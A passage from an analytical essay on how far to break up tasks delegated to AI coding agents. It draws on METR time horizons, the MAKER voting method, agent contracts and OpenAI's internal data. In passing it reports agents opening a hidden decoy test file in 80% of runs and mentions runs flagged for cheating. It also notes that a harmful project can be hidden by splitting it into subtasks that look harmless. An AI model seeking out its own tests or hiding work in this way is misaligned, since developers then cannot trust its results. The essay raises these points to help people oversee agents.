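The main objection to this view is that a developer who waits until the end may receive more than she can check. In Anthropic's sessions, Claude averaged 2,400 words per turn, so four turns would produce nearly 10,000 words. A feature that takes a skilled person a day could easily involve more. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), Claude now writes about 90% of Claude Code, and its developers at Anthropic say nobody keeps a complete mental model of it. One pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight.

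Delegating whole tasks may also make people worse at checking them. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 52 developers, in which AI assistance lowered scores on a comprehension test except when people used it for explanations instead of delegation. Large delegations seem to depend on domain knowledge to work, so this is a serious problem for developers who are still learning.

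Supporters reply that she can run tests, watch a demonstration and read a summary of the important decisions, much as a manager accepts an engineering team's work without reading every line. Cognition is designing its products around this idea. Its *Meet Devin, your team's autonomous software engineer* advertises that the agent can record a video of itself clicking through what it has built. *Cognition launches Devin Bots, a persistent software development agent* (Shao, 2026) describes a newer product that divides projects lasting days or weeks among several agents. Scott Wu, Cognition's chief executive, told Shao that engineers need more ways to inspect results as models improve, and gave such a video as an example.

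The reply works best when a short test captures nearly everything that matters. Yan points out that the most spectacular agent projects, including a web browser and a compiler (which translates code into a form a computer can run), had simple, verifiable criteria for success, but most real software doesn't. Single sign-on is in between. A video of ten successful logins would not reveal that the feature trusts unverified email addresses. Asking to see that case is probably a better use of her attention than reading thirty files in order, but she has to know the danger exists. Cognition itself says that models struggle to infer what users intend, respect unstated constraints, and anticipate the long-term consequences of their changes. Tests and demonstrations are likely to miss the same things if the agent decides what to include in them.

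The reply also depends on this evidence being reasonably independent of the agent that did the work. An agent that misunderstands a requirement can repeat the mistake in its code, tests and summary. A reviewer with a fresh context helps, but Yan reports that repeated reviews often keep finding new bugs, so one review can miss many, and Yan doesn't say how many remain at the end. Agents may also look for the tests they will have to pass. When Destefanis and Aste replaced their hidden test file with a decoy, an agent opened it in 80% of 244 runs, although nobody had told the agents to look for it. A developer who relies on acceptance tests should therefore keep some of them where the agent can't read them.

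Whatever the agent does before the final check also has to be reversible. Cognition runs its Devin Bots on separate cloud computers, away from the passwords and keys on engineers' laptops, and lets administrators decide which code and tools each one can use. With restrictions like these, the developer can reject a bad login feature and lose only the time and money spent on it. If the agent can change live customer accounts, she needs to approve those changes before they happen, even if she checks everything else only at the end.

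## The case for dividing work until a machine can check each part

Reviewing every part takes the developer time, and reviewing only at the end may leave her with more code than she can read. People who hold the third view would have programs do most of the checking and would divide the single sign-on work according to which checks are available. A part is small enough when a program can reliably tell whether the agent got it right. Otherwise she, or an orchestrator, should divide it again. When a part fails its check, an agent can retry it without interrupting her, though this helps only if recombining the parts adds fewer errors than the retries remove.

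Under this rule, how long a task takes matters less than whether it has a good test. An agent could translate a whole code library in one go if existing tests cover its behaviour well. A small task such as "Make the login page friendlier" would need to be divided or judged by a person.

### Choosing the check before the task

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind call this rule contract-first decomposition. Under it, a person or agent should delegate a task only if there is a precise way to verify the outcome. If the result is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the delegator keeps dividing the task until each piece can be checked with an available method, such as an automated test or a formal proof, which uses logic to show that a program meets a stated condition.

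They list eleven properties to assess before delegating a task: verifiability, reversibility, complexity, criticality (how bad a failure would be), uncertainty, duration, cost, resource needs, constraints, contextuality (how much background and sensitive information the work requires) and subjectivity (how far success depends on preference). Delegators can skip the procedure for short, predictable, low-stakes tasks, because arranging and checking the work could take more effort than the task is worth.

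For other tasks, the delegator drafts several possible divisions and asks the available agents and people to estimate each one's chance of success, price and completion time. It keeps the rejected divisions in case circumstances change. Agents and people then bid for the subtasks in a market. The winner's contract specifies how each requirement will be verified and the penalty for missing it. It also entitles the winner to compensation if the delegator cancels.

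Before work starts, the two sides agree on how it will be monitored. For routine work, the delegator might check only the result, while long or critical work calls for tracking the intermediate steps too. If agent B passes part of its task to agent C, B checks C's work, sends the original delegator a signed report, and remains responsible for the whole task.

When the work is finished, the delegator can test the result directly, hire an auditor, require a cryptographic proof that a program ran correctly, or have several agents judge the result and reward those who vote with the majority. The worker puts down a deposit beforehand. If the delegator challenges the result within a set period and the two sides can't settle the dispute automatically, a panel of people or agents decides who gets the money. An error discovered later still damages the worker's reputation.

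Tomašev and colleagues propose this framework without experiments. They did not build the market or measure whether contract-first decomposition makes agents succeed more often or helps people notice failures. *DelegateEval* (2026) extends the rule to evaluating whole agent platforms, using concrete deliverables and independent acceptance checks.

*Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (2026) describes a working system for robot software that follows a similar principle. Ordinary code calculates what a missing component must do, given the requirements for the whole robot and what its existing components guarantee. The resulting formulas are both the agent's instructions and the test of its work in a simulator. If the robot breaks a requirement, the program identifies the first violated formula and the component responsible. Deriving the component's test from the requirements for the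 whole robot reduces the risk that components pass their own tests but fail when combined. However, someone first has to write those requirements as formulas.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) took division to its extreme. Its system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with twenty disks. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $D$ disks takes $2^D-1$ moves, which is 1,048,575 for twenty disks. In earlier experiments, a single model writing out the whole solution usually managed five or six disks, and success fell to zero beyond that.

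MAKER gives each agent one move. The agent sees the rules, a general strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returns the next move and the resulting position. The system asks the same model the same question repeatedly until one answer has $k$ more votes than any other. It discards responses that are too long or in the wrong format before counting votes. Overlong responses often came from an agent that had kept repeating the same reasoning. About 10% of responses longer than roughly 700 tokens (words or fragments of words) were wrong, compared with roughly 0.1% of shorter ones.

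Suppose each vote is correct with probability $p$, errors are independent, and every wrong vote goes to the same wrong answer. If $p$ is above one half, the correct answer is more likely to win, and a task of $s$ steps succeeds with probability

$$P = \left(1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}$$

If an agent is right 99% of the time and MAKER accepted its first answer at every step, it would make over 10,000 mistakes in the twenty-disk puzzle. With a required lead of three votes, the wrong answer wins about once in 970,000 steps, which gives a 34% chance of solving the whole puzzle. With a lead of four, it wins about once in 96 million steps, and the chance rises to 99%. Each vote added to the required lead divides the error rate by 99, so a task a hundred times longer needs a lead only about one vote larger.

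Voting also requires fairly small pieces, though they can be larger than a single move. An agent making 1,000 moves would get them all right only about four times in 100,000, so MAKER would need a huge number of attempts before any complete answer took the lead. By Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula, a 95% chance of solving the puzzle would cost about 17,000 times as much with 1,000 moves per agent as with one, but only about twice as much with 100.

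For the real run, the researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, and required the winning answer to lead by three votes. MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Most steps needed only three votes, although one needed 18.

### Why the puzzle suits the method

Every prompt included a known procedure for solving the puzzle. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the agent moves that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. Nobody had to work out how to divide the task, and no agent needed to know why earlier agents had made their moves.

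Each step also has exactly one right answer, so MAKER can count votes by looking for exact matches. Researchers can also check any move against the known solution, which let them measure the model's accuracy on a sample of steps and choose $k$ before paying for the full run. By contrast, three agents writing a signature check for single sign-on would probably produce three different programs. All three might be correct, but their votes would be split until someone found a way to tell which programs were equivalent. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a few lines of ordinary code can also solve the puzzle. They chose it to study whether agents can carry out a long plan, and mostly left planning to future work.

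*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes MAKER's voting, which relies on random repetition, from exact verification. Agreement between copies of a model is good evidence only if the copies make different mistakes. In Towers of Hanoi they mostly do. When researchers ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on 10,000 sampled steps, no step went wrong both times. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) found that models' mistakes on a variant of the puzzle looked like an accumulation of small random errors rather than a failure of reasoning, which helps explain why voting works so well on the puzzle.

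The method works much less well on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces have to change places. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tested it with one-move agents and a required lead of three votes. OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle in 76% of runs with eleven pieces on each side, 16% with twelve and none with thirteen, although the thirteen-piece version takes only 195 moves. At a few hard positions the model chose the same wrong move more than half the time, and extra votes then make that move more likely to win. If an agent is right 40% of the time, the formula gives a 23% chance of getting the step right with a lead of three and less than 2% with a lead of ten.

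Pushkin and Abbé raised success with thirteen pieces to 76% by having agents predict eight moves ahead at difficult positions and combining the overlapping predictions. This helped because an agent that looks ahead can sometimes notice that a move leads to trouble. The best subtask was therefore slightly larger than the smallest possible one.

Even rare shared errors of this kind can ruin a long task. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models them as a hidden fault that changes every agent's error rate at once. If such a fault occurred at one step in 100,000 and made most agents wrong, a million-step task would contain about ten of these steps. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt or using different models to make errors less alike. They also let agents propose and vote on ways of splitting multiplication problems into parts,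 and reached 100% accuracy on pairs of five-digit numbers and 95% on six-digit pairs. This is some evidence that agents can work out how to split a task themselves, though the test used only problems with one right answer.

### The cost of checking

An agent that keeps failing a test may keep trying at the user's expense. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes two agents that spent eleven days asking each other for clarification, in a project that ended with a $47,000 bill. The paper proposes a contract that specifies the input, the output, the skills and tools the agent may use, a resource budget, a time limit, the criteria for success and the conditions for stopping. An orchestrator can issue contracts to other agents, but their combined budgets can't exceed its own.

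Ye and Tan tried this with two of Google's Gemini 2.5 models. In one experiment, one agent wrote programs for 70 problems while another tested them and sent back those that needed work. The contract limited the agents to 50,000 tokens and three rounds. Without it, they had six rounds and no token limit. The contract cut average token use by 90%, from 34,606 to 3,461. The agents solved 37 problems (52.9%) with the contract and 42 (60.0%) without it. The difference in problems solved was not statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss.

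In a second experiment, three agents researched and wrote reports on 50 topics. The orchestrator never allocated more than its total budget, but one agent used 56,000 tokens, exceeding its limit of 40,000, before the system stopped it. This happened because the system can count the tokens in a model call only after the call ends. In a third experiment, agents writing 24 crisis messages used 23% fewer tokens under contract, with no clear change in quality.

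The last experiment compared three contracts on 50 logic puzzles. The agent succeeded on 70% of the puzzles under the fastest contract and 86% under the most generous. The share of puzzles on which it ran out of time fell by the same 16 percentage points, from 26% to 10%, so the time limit alone could explain the difference. Together, the experiments are good evidence that contracts can limit spending, but they don't test contract-first decomposition, because none compared coarse and fine divisions of the same task.

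Contracts can also make agents supply evidence for the final check. In *Software Delegation Contracts*, agents listed the changed files with reasons in 7% of reports from ordinary prompts and 93% of reports under an explicit contract. No agent wrote a section on remaining risks unless the contract required one. Agents under explicit contracts used 13% more tokens and took 38% longer.

Another way to save money is to inspect only some of the results closely. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) considers a customer who can't see which model an AI provider is running, so the provider may secretly substitute a cheaper one. The customer therefore ties payment to quality, and uses a cheap first check to decide whether to pay for a more accurate second one.

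They calculated the best contract from existing data on three OpenAI models answering 805 prompts. The first check was whether an answer had at least 250 characters, and the second was a human comparison with a reference answer, at an assumed cost of $0.30. Under the best contract, only short answers get the human comparison. The payment is $0.47 for a short answer that beats the reference and $0.03 for any long answer. If each answer that beats the reference is worth $2 to the customer, this contract yields an average gain of $1.00 per answer, 14% more than the best contract that doesn't adapt to the first check.

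Under this contract the provider's best choice is GPT-4o, the most expensive of the three models. People would inspect only its short answers, which made up 11% of the total. The customer would accept the long answers unread, although 45% of them failed to beat the reference. Selective inspection can be a sensible way to keep the provider honest and still let many poor answers through. The developer needs the login feature to be safe, so she can't simply copy this policy.

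Saig and colleagues also modelled coding agents, using success rates from a standard benchmark. At the test cost they assumed, the best arrangement was to run three tests, then another 17 if the first results warranted them. They first assumed that the tests were independent. When they let the results depend on each other, further tests became less informative. Tests of one login feature probably depend on each other, particularly if the same agent wrote them.

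### Which parts of single sign-on have a test

The developer can apply the rule by asking, for each of the five parts of single sign-on, what a program could check and what she would still have to decide.

| Part | What a program can check | What a person has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Provider settings | The application rejects incomplete or invalid settings | Which providers to support |
| Redirect and signature check | The application accepts a valid message and rejects altered, expired or unsigned ones | How long a message should remain valid |
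| Matching people to accounts | Each listed case leads to the right account or a refusal | What should happen in each case |
| Sessions and logging out | An old session stops working after logout | Whether logging out should also end the session with the employer's provider |
| Administrator's page | Administrators can change the settings and other users can't | Whether administrators find the page easy to use |

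The rule works best for the signature check, because a program can alter thousands of valid messages and confirm that the application rejects them all. The developer may not need to divide this part further, even if it takes a long time to build.

"Match people to the right account" can't be tested until someone says which account is right. She could divide it into smaller rules: look for the provider's permanent ID first, use an email address only if the provider has verified it, and refuse the login if two accounts match. Each rule has a simple test. But the feature is safe because she decided to refuse unverified addresses, and dividing the task only gave her an occasion to decide that. An orchestrator dividing the same task might write a test that accepts any matching address. The agent's code would then pass every test while accepting unverified addresses.

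Even so, the division can help her oversee the work. She can read a page of cases much faster than thirty changed files, and she may notice that a case such as "unverified address: log in" is wrong. She would find it harder to notice that the list omits unverified addresses. She also needs tests that run a complete login, from the first click to the open session, and then check that the same person appears on the administrator's page. Tests of the separate parts would miss a difference in how those parts identify people.

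### Work that no program can judge

Much valuable work is hard to check automatically. A program can't reliably tell whether a company should offer single sign-on, whether a design will be easy to maintain, or whether a report recommends the right investment. Dividing the report into a hundred factual claims would let a program compare each one with its source, but the recommendation could still be bad even if every claim were correct, and dividing the report further wouldn't fix this.

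Tomašev and colleagues partly allow for this. They would assign some subtasks to people and have people state their preferences and give repeated feedback on subjective work such as designing a logo. This makes the rule more practical but weaker. It becomes advice to separate work that programs can check from work they can't, and to give the second kind to people.

Work can pass its tests and still miss its purpose, as METR's study of project maintainers showed. An agent's own tests may also be too weak to detect anything, and programs can help check for this. In *Software Delegation Contracts*, the researchers deliberately broke working code, for example by removing the signature check on login tokens, and then ran the agents' new tests on it. The tests failed every time, as they should have. This method can confirm that a test detects a particular fault, but someone has to think of the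 fault first.

Very small tasks may also make it harder for agents to notice problems. Meyerson and colleagues argue that narrow tasks are safer because each agent sees and controls little and has less opportunity to collude with others. But Tomašev and colleagues point out that someone can hide a harmful project by splitting it into harmless-looking subtasks. Honest mistakes can escape notice in the same way. An agent that only has to find an account by email address has little reason to ask whether anyone verified the address, while an agent building the whole feature might ask.

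Supporters can fairly reply that people miss such problems too, especially when they have to approve too much. Tomašev and colleagues warn that overseers who receive frequent verification requests may start approving them without much thought. The researchers would let routine work proceed and ask for human judgment where the stakes or uncertainty are high. The developer would then leave the signature check to the tests and spend her time on the account-matching rules. This approach depends on somebody recognising that those rules are the dangerous part, which passing tests won't reveal.

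## Does success fall as tasks get longer?

All three views assume something about how quickly an agent's chance of success falls as a task gets longer. If failures build up steadily with each hour of work, developers gain a lot by keeping each piece short. If agents fail because one decision is hard, or because they weren't told something they needed to know, a short task can fail as easily as a long one. Most of the evidence comes from METR's time horizons and OpenAI's records of its own researchers' work.

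### How METR measures a time horizon

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) collected 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One task, picking out the shell script from a list of four files, takes a person three seconds, while another, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours. A program scores every result.

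To get the human times, METR had professionals with about five years' experience attempt most of the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. Kwa and colleagues took the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which limits the influence of one very slow person. They had to estimate the times for 21 tasks themselves. Each agent tried each task about eight times.

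The researchers fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. If $t$ is the human time for a task, the agent's predicted chance of success is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $\beta$ measures how steeply success falls. As METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) sets out, the 80% horizon follows from the same two numbers:

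$$h_{80} = h\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Kwa and colleagues found that agents' 80% horizons, the task lengths at which they succeed 80% of the time, were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. An agent that succeeds half the time on five-hour tasks would therefore succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 50 to 75 minutes.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts a task as long only if it can't easily be split into independent pieces. It treats a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand.

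### How precise the estimates are

The estimates below for models up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which uses an enlarged set of 228 tasks. The Opus 4.6 estimate comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by METR researcher Cotra (March 2026).

| Model | 50% time horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0 | 0.5–1.8 |
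| o3 | 2.0 | 1.2–3.4 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 | 2.0–8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 | 2.8–12.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 | 5.3–66 |

The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from less than a working day to more than a working week. METR had few tasks that the model couldn't do, so it had little information about the model's limit. The human times for the longest tasks are also uncertain, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks estimated to take eight hours or more.

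When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

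The growth rate of AI agents' time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. This uncertainty matters more to a developer deciding what to delegate now than to forecasters, who care mostly about the trend.

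### A constant risk of failure

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, proposed a simpler description of the same data in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Ord supposed that an agent has the same small chance of a fatal mistake in each minute that a person would need for the task. If the failure rate is $\lambda$ per minute, the chance of getting through $t$ minutes without one is

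$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

Success halves every time the task lengthens by a fixed amount, as with radioactive decay. Writing $T_{50}$ for the length at which success is 50%, the length at which success is $p$ becomes

$$T_p = T_{50}\,\frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}$$

An agent that succeeds half the time at five-hour tasks should therefore succeed 80% of the time at tasks of about 1.6 hours and 99% of the time at tasks of about four minutes. Ord suggested that longer tasks contain more subtasks, and that failing any one of them fails the whole task. This is the reasoning behind keeping tasks small. It also suggests that anyone who needs very high reliability can delegate only very short tasks, even to an agent with a long 50% horizon.

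The measured 80% horizons are 50 to 75 minutes, shorter than the 1.6 hours (96 minutes) the model predicts. The gap is larger for tasks longer than the 50% horizon. The table compares Ord's model with METR's curve for an agent with a 50% horizon of five hours and an 80% horizon of one hour. That five-to-one ratio is in the middle of the range that Kwa and colleagues found.

| Human time for the task | Success with a constant failure rate | Success on METR's curve |
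|---|---:|---:|
| 4 minutes | 99% | 98% |
| 1 hour | 87% | 80% |
| 5 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 10 hours | 25% | 36% |
| 25 hours | 3% | 20% |

Assuming a constant failure rate gives higher success rates than METR's curve on short tasks and much lower ones on long tasks. METR has the least data on long tasks, so the difference at 25 hours depends heavily on the shape of the curve it chose. Nobody can properly check the four-minute figure either. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

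A later reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), used data on 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate, rather than assume, how a task's difficulty for AI varies with the time it takes a human. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but outside that range it rises roughly with the logarithm of human time. If the failure rate per minute of human time were constant, an agent that succeeded on 95% of two-minute tasks would succeed on only 46% of thirty-minute ones, whereas Fithian's result suggests that the two are almost equally hard for an agent. It also means that progress from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than progress from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

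### Unlucky runs or hard tasks

METR's repeated runs of the same tasks suggest that luck only partly explains why agents fail. If the failure rate were constant, failure would be largely a matter of luck, and an agent that failed a task once could succeed on the next attempt. But on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR now runs each task six times, and an agent with a 50% chance of success on every attempt would succeed all six times on only about one task in 64.

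Tasks of the same length evidently differ a great deal in difficulty, and this alone can produce the long tail in METR's curve. Suppose half of a developer's tasks are hard, with success halving for every hour of length, and half are easy, with success halving only every 20 hours. Overall success would be 44% at five hours and 35% at ten, whereas a single constant failure rate fitted to the five-hour figure would predict 19% at ten. The hourly failure rate appears to fall as tasks lengthen only because the easy tasks account for nearly all the successes at ten hours. Ord's model could still be right about each individual task.

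The model also treats the relevant mistakes as fatal, but agents have become better at recovering from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues examined 31 failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model. Repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of GPT-4's failures and 2 of o1's. Giving up too early accounted for 8 of GPT-4's and 16 of o1's. The tasks o1 failed were harder, so the counts aren't directly comparable, but giving up is a different problem from making an unnoticed error that ruins all the later steps.

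This affects what the developer should do after a failure. If the agent fails to build the session code because of an unlucky mistake, she can run it again. If it always fails at that task, all six attempts will fail, and she will have to change the task, the instructions or the agent.

### Long tasks made of easy steps

METR's longer tasks also tend to be harder. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) separates length from difficulty by using a task in which only the length changes. The model receives a list of five-letter words, each with a number. At each turn, the researchers name one or more words, and the model looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. It doesn't need to plan, or to know anything that isn't in the prompt.

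If each step succeeds independently with probability $p$, a model has an even chance of completing $H$ steps, where

$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

If errors are independent, an agent with 99% accuracy per step has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake, and raising its accuracy to 99.9% gives it the same chance of completing 693. An improvement that looks negligible on a short test can therefore make much longer tasks possible. That negligible appearance is the illusion in the paper's title.

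The steps were not independent, because accuracy on each new step fell as the conversation grew. Most of the models made no mistakes on the first turn, but even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being right after 15 turns.

Sinha and colleagues then rewrote the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at the hundredth turn. Accuracy fell somewhat even when the history had no errors, so length had some effect by itself. It fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Larger models showed this effect too. A language model continues the text it is given, and a history full of mistakes seems to make another mistake more likely.

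This is experimental support for the developers who told Park and colleagues that errors build up over a long session. It also explains part of MAKER's success, since each of its agents was given only the previous move and the current position. But self-conditioning largely disappeared in models that reason before answering. Those models could also complete far more steps in one response. GPT-5 completed more than 1,000, and Claude 4 Sonnet came next with 432. Nearly all current agents use such models, so the effect is probably much weaker in them than in the models that showed it most clearly.

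The adding task also gives the model no sign that it has gone wrong, whereas a coding agent can run a test and discover the error. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) tested newer models under these better conditions, with 134 tasks on which experts had spent an average of 57 hours. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each task for 12 hours at a time. They could run their own checks and submit work to a separate program that graded it against hidden criteria and returned feedback.

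Average scores rose throughout the 12 hours, and in smaller trials for up to 72 hours. One long run also beat several independent restarts, the opposite of what we would expect if an agent's own history mainly misled it. Scores on individual tasks rose less smoothly, with long plateaus, sudden breakthroughs and some setbacks.

These results show that more hours of work can help an agent when it gets reliable feedback. An agent working on single sign-on would get such feedback on the signature check, but not on whether the administrator's page is easy to use. The results don't show that agents can finish 57-hour tasks, because EdgeBench awards partial scores on tasks chosen so that no current agent can reach the maximum. It also records the best score so far, which can't fall even if the agent later ruins its work.

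### What happens inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) examined tasks that its own researchers gave to coding agents, rather than tasks written for a benchmark. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would need to do them, and used an AI agent to label each outcome from the task's records. From January to July, success generally rose at several levels of difficulty. But more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention.

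If more than half of the successes involved help, the agents' overall success rate on these tasks was more than twice their unaided rate. A developer who can step in may therefore be able to delegate larger tasks than the unaided figures suggest. The count doesn't measure how much help the agents needed, though. An intervention could be anything from answering one question to redesigning the solution, and some may have been unnecessary. In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which it defined as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days.

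The follow-up report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), measured success without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Tasks in the longer group take roughly twice as long. Under Ord's model, which assumes a constant failure rate, doubling the length squares the success rate, so 46% should fall to 21% and 23% to 5%. METR's curve, with an 80% horizon one-fifth of the 50% horizon, gives 32% and 14%, close to the 35% and 13% that OpenAI reported. The agreement could be partly luck, but it's more evidence that success falls more slowly with length than Ord's model predicts.

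The kind of work made a larger difference. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help on an estimated 79% of tasks monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of tasks writing the code that runs finished models for users. On METR's curve, length alone could explain this gap only if the coding tasks were about 17 times longer than the monitoring tasks. Monitoring can take a person hours because the run takes hours, even if no part of the work is very difficult.

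OpenAI's September analysis left out every task whose outcome was uncertain. If a fifth of the tasks were uncertain and half of the rest succeeded, the true success rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The omitted tasks probably include many whose results are hard to verify, so a person would also struggle to tell whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI's figures may also count some failures as successes, because a classifier can mistake a convincing failure for a success. Even for tasks it scores automatically, METR has several people review runs that its software flags for possible cheating.

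The researchers also didn't keep delegating the same tasks. OpenAI cautioned that comparing March with October doesn't separate improvements in the agents from changes in what people assigned to them. Its September report describes notable growth in the use of agents for monitoring, where success is high. If monitoring grew from 10% to 40% of tasks, and agents succeeded on 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of all others, overall success would rise from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents.

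People may also have started assigning harder work, which would hide some of the improvement. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found that the share of individual users of OpenAI's Codex who delegated at least one task estimated at more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold during the first half of 2026. Grouping tasks by estimated length partly solves this problem, but two four-hour tasks can still differ greatly in difficulty.

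### Length, context and the kind of work

If METR's curve applies, agents working unaided inside OpenAI in October succeeded half the time on tasks that would take a person an estimated two hours or slightly more. METR had put this 50% horizon at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar comparison at 80% success. METR-style horizons, inferred from models' scores on a general capability index, were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam concludes that benchmarks greatly overstate how long a task agents can handle in real research.

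Some of the gap may come from whose time the researchers are counting. METR's human testers had never seen the tasks before. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the code's maintainers to fix a small set of METR's own coding issues. The agents succeeded about as often as the contractors' times would predict, and less often than the maintainers' times would. If OpenAI's estimates refer to researchers who know the code, two hours of their time could correspond to between 10 and 36 hours on METR's scale. That would explain the difference at 50% success, but probably not all of Naam's factor of 33.

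Messiness, METR's term for the ways real work differs from a tidy test problem, may account for some of the rest. METR scored its longer tasks on 16 such features, including novelty, limited resources and surroundings that change while the agent works. Among tasks of similar length, models did worse on the messier ones, but they improved over time at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks. Kwa and colleagues also noticed that agents struggled when they received no clear feedback or had to seek out information they hadn't been given.

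Judgment remains a weakness in newer models. One task in METR's November update required models to design new tests of AI systems. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Time horizons differ even among technical tasks that a program can score. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's approach to unusual machine-learning problems and estimates GPT-5's horizon at 14.5 hours, with an interval of 8.6 to 24.1. METR's own estimate for GPT-5 was 3.6 hours.

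Task length is a useful guide to an agent's chance of success when the differences in length are large. METR's original tasks take humans between one second and 30 hours, and the logarithm of that time accounts for about 80% of the variation in average success across the tasks. An agent is much more likely to complete a ten-minute task than a ten-hour one. But whether a task takes two hours or four matters much less than what the work is, whether the agent has the information it needs, and whether it can find out that it has made a mistake.

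If the ratio from METR's coding issues applies, the developer's one-day single sign-on feature would take a contractor one to four working weeks, well beyond the range where METR trusts its estimates. She would learn more from how agents have done on similar parts of her own application. Dividing the feature should help most if its difficulty is spread over many steps that can each go wrong, but it will help less if most of the risk lies in one decision, because one of the parts will still contain that decision. An agent that receives only the account-matching rules has a much shorter task, but it still lacks the information that some employees share an email address.

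## Does dividing a task make agents more reliable?

Dividing a task doesn't in itself make success more likely. Suppose single sign-on consists of ten parts, and an agent gets each one right 93.3% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all ten are right is $0.933^{10}$, or about 50%. The chance is the same whether one agent builds all ten parts or ten agents build one each.

Dividing a task makes an agent more reliable when each part can be checked and retried. Suppose a check finds every error, and the agent then gets one more attempt. If the developer checks only the whole feature, the agent succeeds 75% of the time. If she checks each part, it succeeds about 96% of the time, because it repeats only the parts that failed. Retries then add about 7% to the agent's work on average, compared with 50% when she checks only the whole feature.

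An imperfect check removes most of this advantage. If an agent gets a part right with probability $p$, and the check catches a share $c$ of errors, then after one retry the part is right with probability

$$p' = p + (1-p)\,c\,p$$

If a check catches half the errors, ten separately checked parts all succeed about 70% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the undivided task. More retries barely help, because the agent retries only when the check catches an error. Even with unlimited retries, the success rate would be about 70% for the divided task and 67% for the undivided one.

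The calculation assumes that the check never rejects correct work, that it is as accurate on a whole feature as on a part, and that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. The last assumption is doubtful, since METR found that agents fail some tasks every time. Most importantly, the calculation assumes that the parts combine without error. The table below keeps the perfect check and the single retry, but its last column adds a 2% chance, for each pair of neighbouring parts, that the two don't fit together and nobody notices.

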